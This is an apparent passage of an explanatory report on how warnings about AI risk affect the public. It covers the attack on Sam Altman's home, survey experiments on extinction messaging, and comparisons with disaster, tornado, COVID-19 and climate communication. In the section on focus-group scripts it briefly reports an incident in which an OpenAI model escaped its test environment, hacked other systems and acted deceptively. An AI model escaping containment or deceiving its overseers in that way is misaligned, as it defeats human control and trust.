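*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had found him guilty at that stage.

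### Does alarming rhetoric bear responsibility?

After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI condemned the violence. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Moreno-Gama had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, and that it remained unclear what moved him from talk to violence.

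People who blame the rhetoric can make a serious argument even if nobody called for an attack. If a speaker says a handful of named executives will soon kill everybody, a listener may reason that stopping them by force is self-defence. Yudkowsky also wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, as they do other agreements, and not what a private person should do, but an unstable reader may miss the distinction.

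On the other side, millions of people have heard that AI could cause extinction and almost none have attacked anyone, so the warning alone explains very little of the violence. A crime also doesn't make a warning false. If people had to keep quiet about any danger that might provoke a disturbed listener, nobody could warn about climate change or an epidemic. Violence would also fail by the campaigners' own reasoning, because the race they describe involves several companies and at least two governments and would continue without any one executive.

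Speakers still choose how they describe the danger. Someone who believes that extinction is likely can say so, explain that competition pushes each company forward, and name a law that would slow them all down. This account is as alarming as one about murderous executives, but it encourages angry listeners to write to a legislator rather than hate a person. It would probably not have stopped someone determined to attack, and campaigners can't know who is listening.

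Some hostile acts near AI companies may have nothing to do with talk about extinction. Caroline Orr Bueno, a behavioural scientist quoted in The News International's *New research reveals rising levels of AI anxiety across the US*, said that most people who dislike AI worry far more about their pay and the cost of utilities than about killer machines. Two days after the petrol bomb, somebody fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, an offence that doesn't require an intention to hit him or a motive related to AI.

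## Experiments that test messages about AI risk

A *survey experiment* can show how a warning affects people by giving different texts to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the texts. Personal accounts can't show this, because someone who loses sleep after reading about AI might have lost it anyway. Researchers have run survey experiments on several kinds of message about AI, and campaigners have added some weaker studies without random assignment.

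### How far a single text changes beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests of extinction warnings, three experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. The second experiment recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons, and the other two recruited only Americans. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, another saw five about present harms such as biased decisions, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

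On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is roughly the change there would be if one participant in four moved up one point and the rest stayed the same. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by chance.

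Arguments about AI risk also barely change people's probability estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. Their first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. After reading, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, though the pollsters presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants found it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, so many of their answers were probably close to noise.

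A longer and more frightening text changed opinions more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One excerpt compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures. Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions before and after reading the packet. Afterwards they rated AI as worse for society than they had before, and were less confident that testing AI systems could prevent harm. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The results on loss of human control were inconclusive, possibly because there were so few participants.

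The drop in confidence about testing is less certain than the result about society. Hou and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society in the same words before and after the packet, but they asked different questions about testing each time, with the same set always first. The second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers. If the drop is real, it is a problem for campaigners, because testing before release is one of the main measures they ask for, and in Witte's model a frightened person acts only if she thinks the action works.

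Most of their experiment tested whether describing software in human terms, such as saying that models "think", changed readers' opinions. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without this language, and it made little or no difference. Writers can probably worry less that "the AI wants" will frighten readers more than "the system is built to", at least in a single article.

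### An evening at Harvard

The most dramatic figures come from a 13-minute talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

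The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their answers leave out regulation that might lower the risk.

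The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the event provides almost no evidence about young people. People who chose to attend a talk on why everyone might die were presumably open to persuasion. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have included some who left unconvinced.

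The study also had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments. Some people might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about the subject, or because they felt they should after hearing a speaker make his case. The organisers could have offered places by lottery and asked the people who missed out the same questions that evening. Soares was also the speaker, a co-author of the paper and an author of the book, though the paper discusses most of these weaknesses.

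Its most interesting result is that newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate, and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Even this result needs caution, because people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when hearing a striking new argument might have made them decide they had known less than they thought.

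### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. If they are right, a campaign about extinction could leave society less prepared for AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the critics' claim.

The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause present harms slightly higher than the control group did. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that fell just short of significance after correction. This is the project's best evidence for distraction, but the third and largest experiment found a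 small change in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The readers in the second experiment also rated present harms as more likely, but the third experiment did not reproduce that result either.

Across the groups, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe but thought the impact of the two would be about equally large. The title of the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is therefore slightly misleading, because participants doubted the likelihood of catastrophe more than its severity.

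The experiments settle the question better for individual opinion than for politics. A person can rate many dangers as serious, but a legislative committee that spends time on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their article reports the separate ratings instead. A study of committee agendas, news coverage or grants would test the critics' concern more directly. But the burden of proof has shifted to the critics, because the simplest form of their claim, that readers who fear extinction stop caring about bias, has failed in a large test.

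### Nearer dates and closer dangers

If people ignore AI because it seems far away, an earlier date should worry them more. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a fourth group received no forecast. Participants then said when they expected AI to automate their own and other people's jobs, how worried they were about losing work, and which policies they supported.

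Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried. Only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about losing work than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable, but the order of the three groups may also be due to chance. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in the abstract that reading the texts raised concern somewhat when the researchers combined the three groups. The news that experts expect AI to replace workers seems to have mattered more than the year.

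Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining did not change. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed a smaller effect, but one brief text with an alarming date did not greatly increase support for retraining. Menon and Zhang did not test how much people trusted the forecasts.

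Giving a date may also be a poor way to make a danger feel close. Construal level theory predicts that people think more concretely about near events, but a nurse who reads "2030" does not learn what would change on her ward. Showing people AI doing their own work may be more effective. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing their most frequent work task. The videos affected support for restricting technology, such as by taxing automation or regulating AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

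In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer technique that nobody seems to have tried on AI risk. They asked Americans to write a story about their own lives under a future event, while an AI system suggested the next few words. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, used a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert's story about the same issue or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

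| Effect of writing about oneself, against the expert's story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt (d) | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Support for policies (d) | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Both experiments made the danger feel closer by nearly the same amount, but only support for satellite security rose much. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because satellites are a less polarising subject. They also asked more policy questions, and finer-grained ones, in the second experiment, so the first may have missed some of the change. In the science experiment, almost all of the gain in support came from people who knew little about the issue, a pattern similar to the one at Harvard. AI has been in the news for years and is becoming a partisan issue, so support for AI policy may respond more like support for science funding than support for satellite security.

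### Hopeful, alarming and balanced statements

The best comparison of hope and alarm concerns jobs. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician, which came in three versions:

- **Optimistic:** automation and AI will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will destroy jobs and make working conditions worse, and the politician will protect workers.
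- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, and the politician will both promote the technology and protect workers.

In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement was fairly close to conditional optimism, yet it had more than half the effect of the pessimistic one, which combined alarm with a promise of protection.

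The results were less clear for particular policies. Reading any of the three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps reminding people that AI matters is enough to make them want something done about it.

The researchers then offered everyone three petitions on Change.org. Readers of the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians who raise the subject make people less ready to mobilise, but this claim appears to rest mainly on these two groups. The drop among readers of the optimistic statement fits Oettingen's finding that pleasant visions of the future reduce effort. The drop among readers of the balanced statement is harder to explain, though the statement may have left them unsure which side to take.

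Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to the real website, and about 3% of participants signed. Some of the others may have disliked signing in public or tired of the survey, and some people always drop out when there is an extra click. Even so, only about one in fourteen of those who said they would sign did so, which is a good reason to distrust any study that measures only intentions. The balanced petition received 52% of signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Most signers therefore chose a position close to that of the message that had not increased willingness to sign.

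These results may not apply to messages about extinction. A voter who hears a hopeful speech about jobs can imagine the jobs, but a hopeful message about extinction would have to explain how people could prevent it.

### Which messages would mobilise people?

Several organisations that want stricter rules on AI have asked which subjects would move the public to demand such rules. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

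They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random. Participants picked the strongest and the weakest, based on how likely each message would make them to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each participant saw each message three or four times. A message that participants chose as strongest about as often as weakest scored around zero.

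Jobs ranked first among the six themes, followed by children and then weapons. Existential risk ranked last overall. It was last or second-to-last in most groups in the population, but ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Nobody signed or wrote anything, so the experiment tests which message people prefer when they think about acting. It also measures only relative preference. A respondent who would sign a petition about any of the four messages on her screen and one who would sign none give identical answers if both pick jobs as strongest and extinction as weakest. The ranking therefore can't show that the message about jobs would mobilise anyone, or that the message about extinction would fail to. The paper also describes the task in places as choosing the most "compelling" message, and people can find a message compelling without acting on it.

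With only three messages per theme, a single bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line in which a speaker says that an AI therapist made him doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme averaged zero. The method does have an advantage over asking people to rate each message separately, because many people would call all 18 important.

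The researchers' focus groups cast doubt on their leading theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore lead a bookkeeper to take an evening course instead of writing to her representative. The course would help her prepare, but it isn't the mobilisation the campaigners want.

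The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations partnered on the study, and Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to build public pressure with their paper, so they had a reason to want a clear answer. But people who worry about extinction might have preferred to find that warnings of extinction persuade the public, so their interest does not obviously explain this result.

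Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their ranking. They rely partly on terror management theory, which predicts that people react defensively to reminders of death, and add that people underestimate exponential growth. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they ranked third. Simple disbelief would explain the same result, and the survey did not measure defensiveness or thoughts of death. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

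Their strategy also depends on anger about jobs, or about chatbots that harm children, leading to general rules that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for companies. They admit that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. A law written to protect teenagers wouldn't cover a system that hides what it is doing unless legislators deliberately added provisions for that, and no message test can show whether they would.

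### Messengers and proposed actions

Disbelief also seems to have been the problem in focus groups from the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to react to a script as they listened. The July script said listeners should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

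For the August script, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

This may be the most useful lead for anyone writing a warning, but the evidence is weak. The firm did not assign people to scripts at random, published no scores, and changed other things between the rounds. The August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A randomised test with two scripts that differ only in the messenger would be cheap to run.

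An argument from expert opinion raised risk estimates least in the AI Impacts poll, but this may not mean that experts make poor messengers. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants had started with an average of 24%, so it gave many of them a reason to *lower* their estimate. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates the most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new kinds of agent. The outlet that carries a warning may also matter. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, found that they generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

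Naming specific policies seems to help. Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, participants in the dial tests supported all six measures in the July script, including mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals doubted that the measures would work, because companies might ignore them or the government might enforce them badly. Witte would call this low response efficacy, which a stronger warning would not fix.

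The firm also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which promised longer lives, more food and an endlessly patient tutor for every child. Listeners did not believe most of it. Engagious presents the safety message as the "compelling" one, so an optimistic script written by a skilled techno-optimist might have done better.

None of these studies randomly added a proposed action to an otherwise identical warning, the comparison that mattered most in the health experiments. Researchers could do this by giving everyone the same warning and asking some readers, chosen at random, to write to their representative before a vote. If those readers wrote more letters, campaigners would know that the advice from health research also applies to AI.

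### Feelings, actions and time

The table summarizes the main studies' findings. A dash means the researchers did not measure the outcome. "Unreported" means they measured it but their article gives no result.

| Study | Belief | Emotion | Policy support | Intended action | Observed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Expected dates of job loss hardly changed | Slightly more worry about job loss | No change | — | — |
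| Hoes and Gilardi | AI seemed more able to cause catastrophe | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unclear |
| AI Impacts | Estimated risk rose by about 1.3% | — | — | — | — |
| Hou and colleagues | AI seemed worse for society | — | — | — | — |
| Kestin and Soares | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | — | "Global priority" rose from 93% to 96% | — | — |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | — | — | — | Jobs ranked first, existential risk last | — |
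| Battiston and colleagues | — | — | Demand for intervention: −2.6 points (optimistic), +4.0 (balanced), +6.7 (pessimistic) | About 3 points lower after the optimistic and balanced statements | About 3% signed, all groups together |

Hoes and Gilardi list both supporting and signing a petition among their outcomes, but do not say whether the petition was real. Battiston and colleagues observed signatures, but so few people signed that they could be reasonably sure of detecting a statement's effect only if it raised or lowered the signing rate by more than a percentage point, about a third of the overall rate.

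Emotion is the largest gap in the table relative to its importance. Menon and Zhang asked about worry over work, but no study in the table reports whether an extinction warning left readers anxious, angry or hopeful, or whether they slept badly afterward. Campaigners therefore have almost no evidence here about the distress their messages cause. None of the researchers asked about private preparation either, such as whether people later saved money or learned a skill.

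The studies in the table also did not test whether an effect lasts longer than a week. Researchers measured effects in the same sitting as the message or, at Harvard, on the same evening. An effect could disappear by the next morning. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to notice after one text could also build up over months of headlines.

Most experiments on AI risk have shown people only one side, but outside an experiment people usually hear both. In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, though many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The first-round sample was tiny, but its participants were in much the same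 position as someone who reads Amodei's warning and Huang's reply in the same news story.

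## Alarm and reassurance in disasters, pandemics and climate campaigns

Most experiments on messages about AI have recorded only what people thought a few minutes after reading one. Researchers who study disasters, epidemics and older campaigns have more often found out what people did. Some of their findings contradict the belief that bad news will make the public panic, which is a common reason for withholding it.

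### Panic is rare

Many sociologists use "panic" for flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when a parent runs from a fire and leaves a small child behind. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, concluded that such flight is very rare, usually involves only a handful of people and is soon over. The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. People usually flee wildly only when they feel trapped in a confined space, the exits are closing, running seems the only way to survive and nobody is there to help. Clarke (2002) reports that American investigators found that even the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War had caused little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the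 Tokyo firestorm.

The best-known story of mass panic is largely false. In 1938 an American radio play presented a Martian invasion as news, and an early study described listeners fleeing their homes. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience gave the invasion any credence, and that the accounts of flight came from sensational newspaper stories rather than the study's own survey. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear plant accident. Within an hour, other media were describing widespread panic, but a systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything in response and nobody had fled.

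People in real danger mostly help each other. In a nightclub fire that killed about 160 people, most of those inside cooperated instead of fighting their way out. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) cites similar evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes and terrorist attacks. But about 15% of people freeze in an emergency, and in some evacuations people act selfishly and coordinate badly.

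These findings concern physical flight, so they don't show that alarming news is harmless. Frightened people who act calmly in a burning building may still sleep badly for months. Quarantelli also left out financial panics, and some reactions to AI forecasts could resemble a bank run more than an escape from a fire. A saver who withdraws her money because she expects others to do so is behaving sensibly, but if thousands do the same, the bank fails. Employers who pause hiring because of AI forecasts could do harm in the same way.

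Hopelessness also differs from panic. Quarantelli notes that people who see no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, do not panic, because people run only when they have some hope of escape. A reader convinced that extinction is unavoidable is more like the crew than like someone near a closing exit, so officials who worry about such readers should worry about despair rather than panic.

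### What officials do when they expect panic

Drury and colleagues describe a "don't tell them—they'll only panic" mindset among the authorities. Event stewards use code words for a fire so that the crowd won't understand them, and response agencies hold back information. Withholding information can create the problem it is meant to prevent, because people become more anxious when they feel they are told too little, and they can't escape a fire they don't know about.

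Professionals are not much better informed than anyone else. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) mentions an Israeli study in which police, ambulance and fire crews believed some myths about public behaviour more strongly than the general public did. The paper reviews 21 sources, 14 of which discuss the belief that people panic. It concludes that believing these myths leads commanders to restrict information and treat a disaster as a security problem.

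However, 13 of the 21 sources are theoretical papers, and only one study directly tested whether people who believe the myths prefer different responses. There is good evidence that panic is rare, and there are many case histories of officials acting on a fear of it. It is much less certain how many people have died because officials stayed silent.

### What makes a warning work

In a widely used 1990 review of emergency warnings, the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen advised officials to tell people what the danger is, where it will strike, how long they have, what they should do and who is issuing the warning. People rarely act immediately, even on a good warning. They first look out of the window, ring a neighbour or turn on the television to check it, so they are more likely to act if a second source agrees with the first.

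The 1977 nightclub fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky shows why the details of a warning matter. A teenage busboy named Walter Bailey walked onto the stage, pointed out the exits and asked the audience to leave because there was a fire. Some people hesitated, thinking he was part of the comedy act, but many left, and survivors credited him with saving hundreds of lives. His warning named a danger and an action that everyone in the room could take, but a busboy on a comedian's stage had little obvious authority.

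Some warnings about AI can meet this standard. Suppose a bank tells its customers that criminals are using AI to imitate relatives' voices over the phone, and that anyone who gets an urgent request for money should hang up and call the relative back. Customers learn what the danger is and what to do, and they probably trust their bank about fraud. They get no such instruction from a statement that AI could end humanity, and if it comes from a company building the technology, they may not trust the source either.

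### False alarms and tornadoes

People who fear that failed predictions about AI will make the public stop listening can look for evidence in tornado warnings, which are frequent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that, on average, 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that a tornado killed more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, and injuries by a similar proportion. Because the study measured deaths rather than what people say they would do, it is unusually strong evidence that false alarms do harm.

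In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents didn't know the rate and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

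Both results could be right. Survey respondents may misremember what they did, or may claim to have taken shelter because they know they should have. A false-alarm effect could also be too small to detect in a survey of a few thousand people and still cause deaths over nearly twenty years of tornadoes. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

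Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal, so simply trading earlier warnings for fewer false alarms would not save lives overall. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since adopted a higher threshold for a warning, and that Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms despite the obvious risks.

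Warnings also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters then warned whole counties, so many people took cover from storms that would not reach them. Since 2007 forecasters have outlined the storm's likely path instead. This disturbs fewer people while still covering the same storms, so making warnings more precise is a better way to reduce false alarms than withholding them.

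Earlier work by the same economists, summarised by Black and Ashley (2011), found that tornado warnings reduced casualties when they gave up to about 15 minutes' notice, but that more people died with longer notice than with no warning at all. People may decide that nothing is coming if the tornado doesn't arrive soon. Someone who hears in 2026 that AI may transform work by 2030 could decide the same during the years of waiting.

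However, a tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, and people in Oklahoma can learn from dozens of them. The public has heard few AI forecasts with specific dates, and would have no chance to learn from a correct forecast of extinction. Tornado research therefore gives more support for being careful with near-term predictions, such as forecasts of unemployment, than for predicting how people will react to warnings of extinction.

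### Early reassurance about COVID-19

On 9 March 2020, President Trump wrote that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before while "life & the economy go on", and that the new coronavirus had so far caused 546 confirmed cases and 22 deaths. The comparison was misleading because it set a year of flu deaths against the first weeks of a fast-spreading disease. By the end of April, COVID-19 had killed more than 60,000 Americans. In a recorded interview on 19 March, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid creating a panic.

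We can't judge how reassurance affects a population from one president's statements, because nobody knows how Americans would have behaved without them. Two groups of economists found better comparisons. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared two Fox News presenters: Tucker Carlson, who warned about the virus early, and Sean Hannity, who dismissed it for several weeks longer. Places where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths in the first months of the pandemic. In Brazil, Nicolás Ajzenman and colleagues used mobile phone location data and found that after President Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger, people in areas that supported him stayed at home less than people elsewhere.

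Neither research team could randomly assign people to a presenter or a president, though both tried to rule out other explanations. The studies suggest that false reassurance from a trusted speaker can stop people from protecting themselves. The effect also depends on the audience, since Bolsonaro's speech had far less influence where voters disliked him.

### Did fear make people comply?

Harper, Satchell and colleagues (2020), in *Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 324 people, most of them in Britain, on 27 and 28 March 2020. People who were more afraid of the virus reported changing their behaviour more, for instance by washing their hands or keeping away from others. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in fear explained about a tenth of the differences in reported behaviour. Political views and moral values predicted almost nothing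 once the researchers controlled for fear. They concluded that the fear was "functional" and that clinicians should not assume it was a disorder.

The study can't show that fear caused the precautions. A man whose wife has severe asthma may be both more afraid and more careful because of her. Staying at home watching the death toll may also have made people more afraid. Participants also described their own behaviour days after the British government had told everyone to stay at home, when few would have liked to admit breaking the rules.

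The measure of behaviour has another weakness. Two of its seven items were stockpiling food and stockpiling medicine, which the authorities were not asking people to do. Someone who stockpiled could therefore score higher than someone who only kept their distance. Working from home was another item, so a bus driver would score lower than an equally frightened accountant.

*Affective States During the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that fear and related feelings were the best predictors of reported compliance at the beginning of the first wave, at its peak and afterwards. Positive feelings about how governments and other people were responding also helped predict compliance, but only at the peak. *Managing Fear During Pandemics* describes a study in which fear at the start of the pandemic predicted whether people had been vaccinated 14 months later. The fear clearly came before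 the vaccination, but an underlying difference between people, such as poor health, could explain both.

*Perceptions of personal and public risk* reports that people complied more if they thought the virus was a serious risk to the public, but not if they thought their own risk was higher than other people's. Nearly everyone reported complying, so the researchers had little variation to explain. Still, the result suggests that people don't have to think they are at greater risk than others to act on a shared danger.

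Fear may make people obey rules without making them accept those rules. Kehr, Bakaç and colleagues (2022) surveyed 313 New Yorkers for *The Role of Death-Anxiety-Induced Fear of COVID-19* and found that people who were more anxious about death were more afraid of the virus and complied more with the rules, but were no more likely to accept them. Preparing for AI currently requires little obedience from the public and depends more on whether voters accept rules for companies. The finding about compliance is therefore less relevant to AI than the finding about acceptance, although it is better supported.

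The surveys compare people whose fear varied widely, but only an experiment could settle whether frightening people made them more careful. The pandemic experiment described earlier couldn't settle this because its alarming article hardly changed how threatened readers felt.

### The climate experiment in 63 countries

The largest experiment on alarming messages about a global danger concerns climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short texts and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, intended to make readers feel bad. Others asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, appealed to them to work together, or made the danger feel nearer. A control group read a passage of literature.

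The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could do up to eight pages of dull work, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page, and the project planted 333,333 trees.

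| Outcome | Most effective text or exercise | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the danger feel nearer | +2.3% |
| Support for policies | Letter to a child | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | Alarming text | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No improvement |

The alarming text had by far the largest effect in the experiment, and it made even people who doubted climate change more willing to share. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

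The same text may make people share more and work less simply because sharing takes less time and patience. Someone who has just read something upsetting may want to tell others about it but not want to spend ten minutes counting digits. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that a frightening account makes one tree seem pointless, which is close to the weak response efficacy in Witte's model of fear appeals.

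The time each intervention took is another likely cause of the reduced tree planting. The texts and exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and survey participants have limited time. Alarm can't be the whole explanation, because the letter to a child and the appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither was a message of doom. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting, but some of the reductions remained.

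A third possibility is that people who had agreed to share felt they had done their part. Participants who were willing to share also planted more trees on average, which is evidence against this. But that comparison is between different people, and committed environmentalists would do more of both regardless of what they had read.

Even the result on sharing shows only what participants said they intended to do, since nobody checked whether they posted the fact on social media. The effort task measured actual behavior, but half of the participants completed all eight pages, so no message could have made that half do more. Searching for digits is also an odd substitute for civic action, because a person who finds the task futile might still vote for a candidate who promises to cut emissions.

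The experiment gives campaigners a reason not to judge a message by how widely it spreads. An alarming post about AI might reach millions of people and leave them less willing to do anything that takes effort, such as reading a bill before writing to a legislator about it. The experiment offers little support for hopeful campaigns either, since none of the gentler texts increased effort. Experts could not have told campaigners which message to choose, because when the researchers asked academics to predict the American results, their predictions for tree planting were no better than simply assuming that no text would work.

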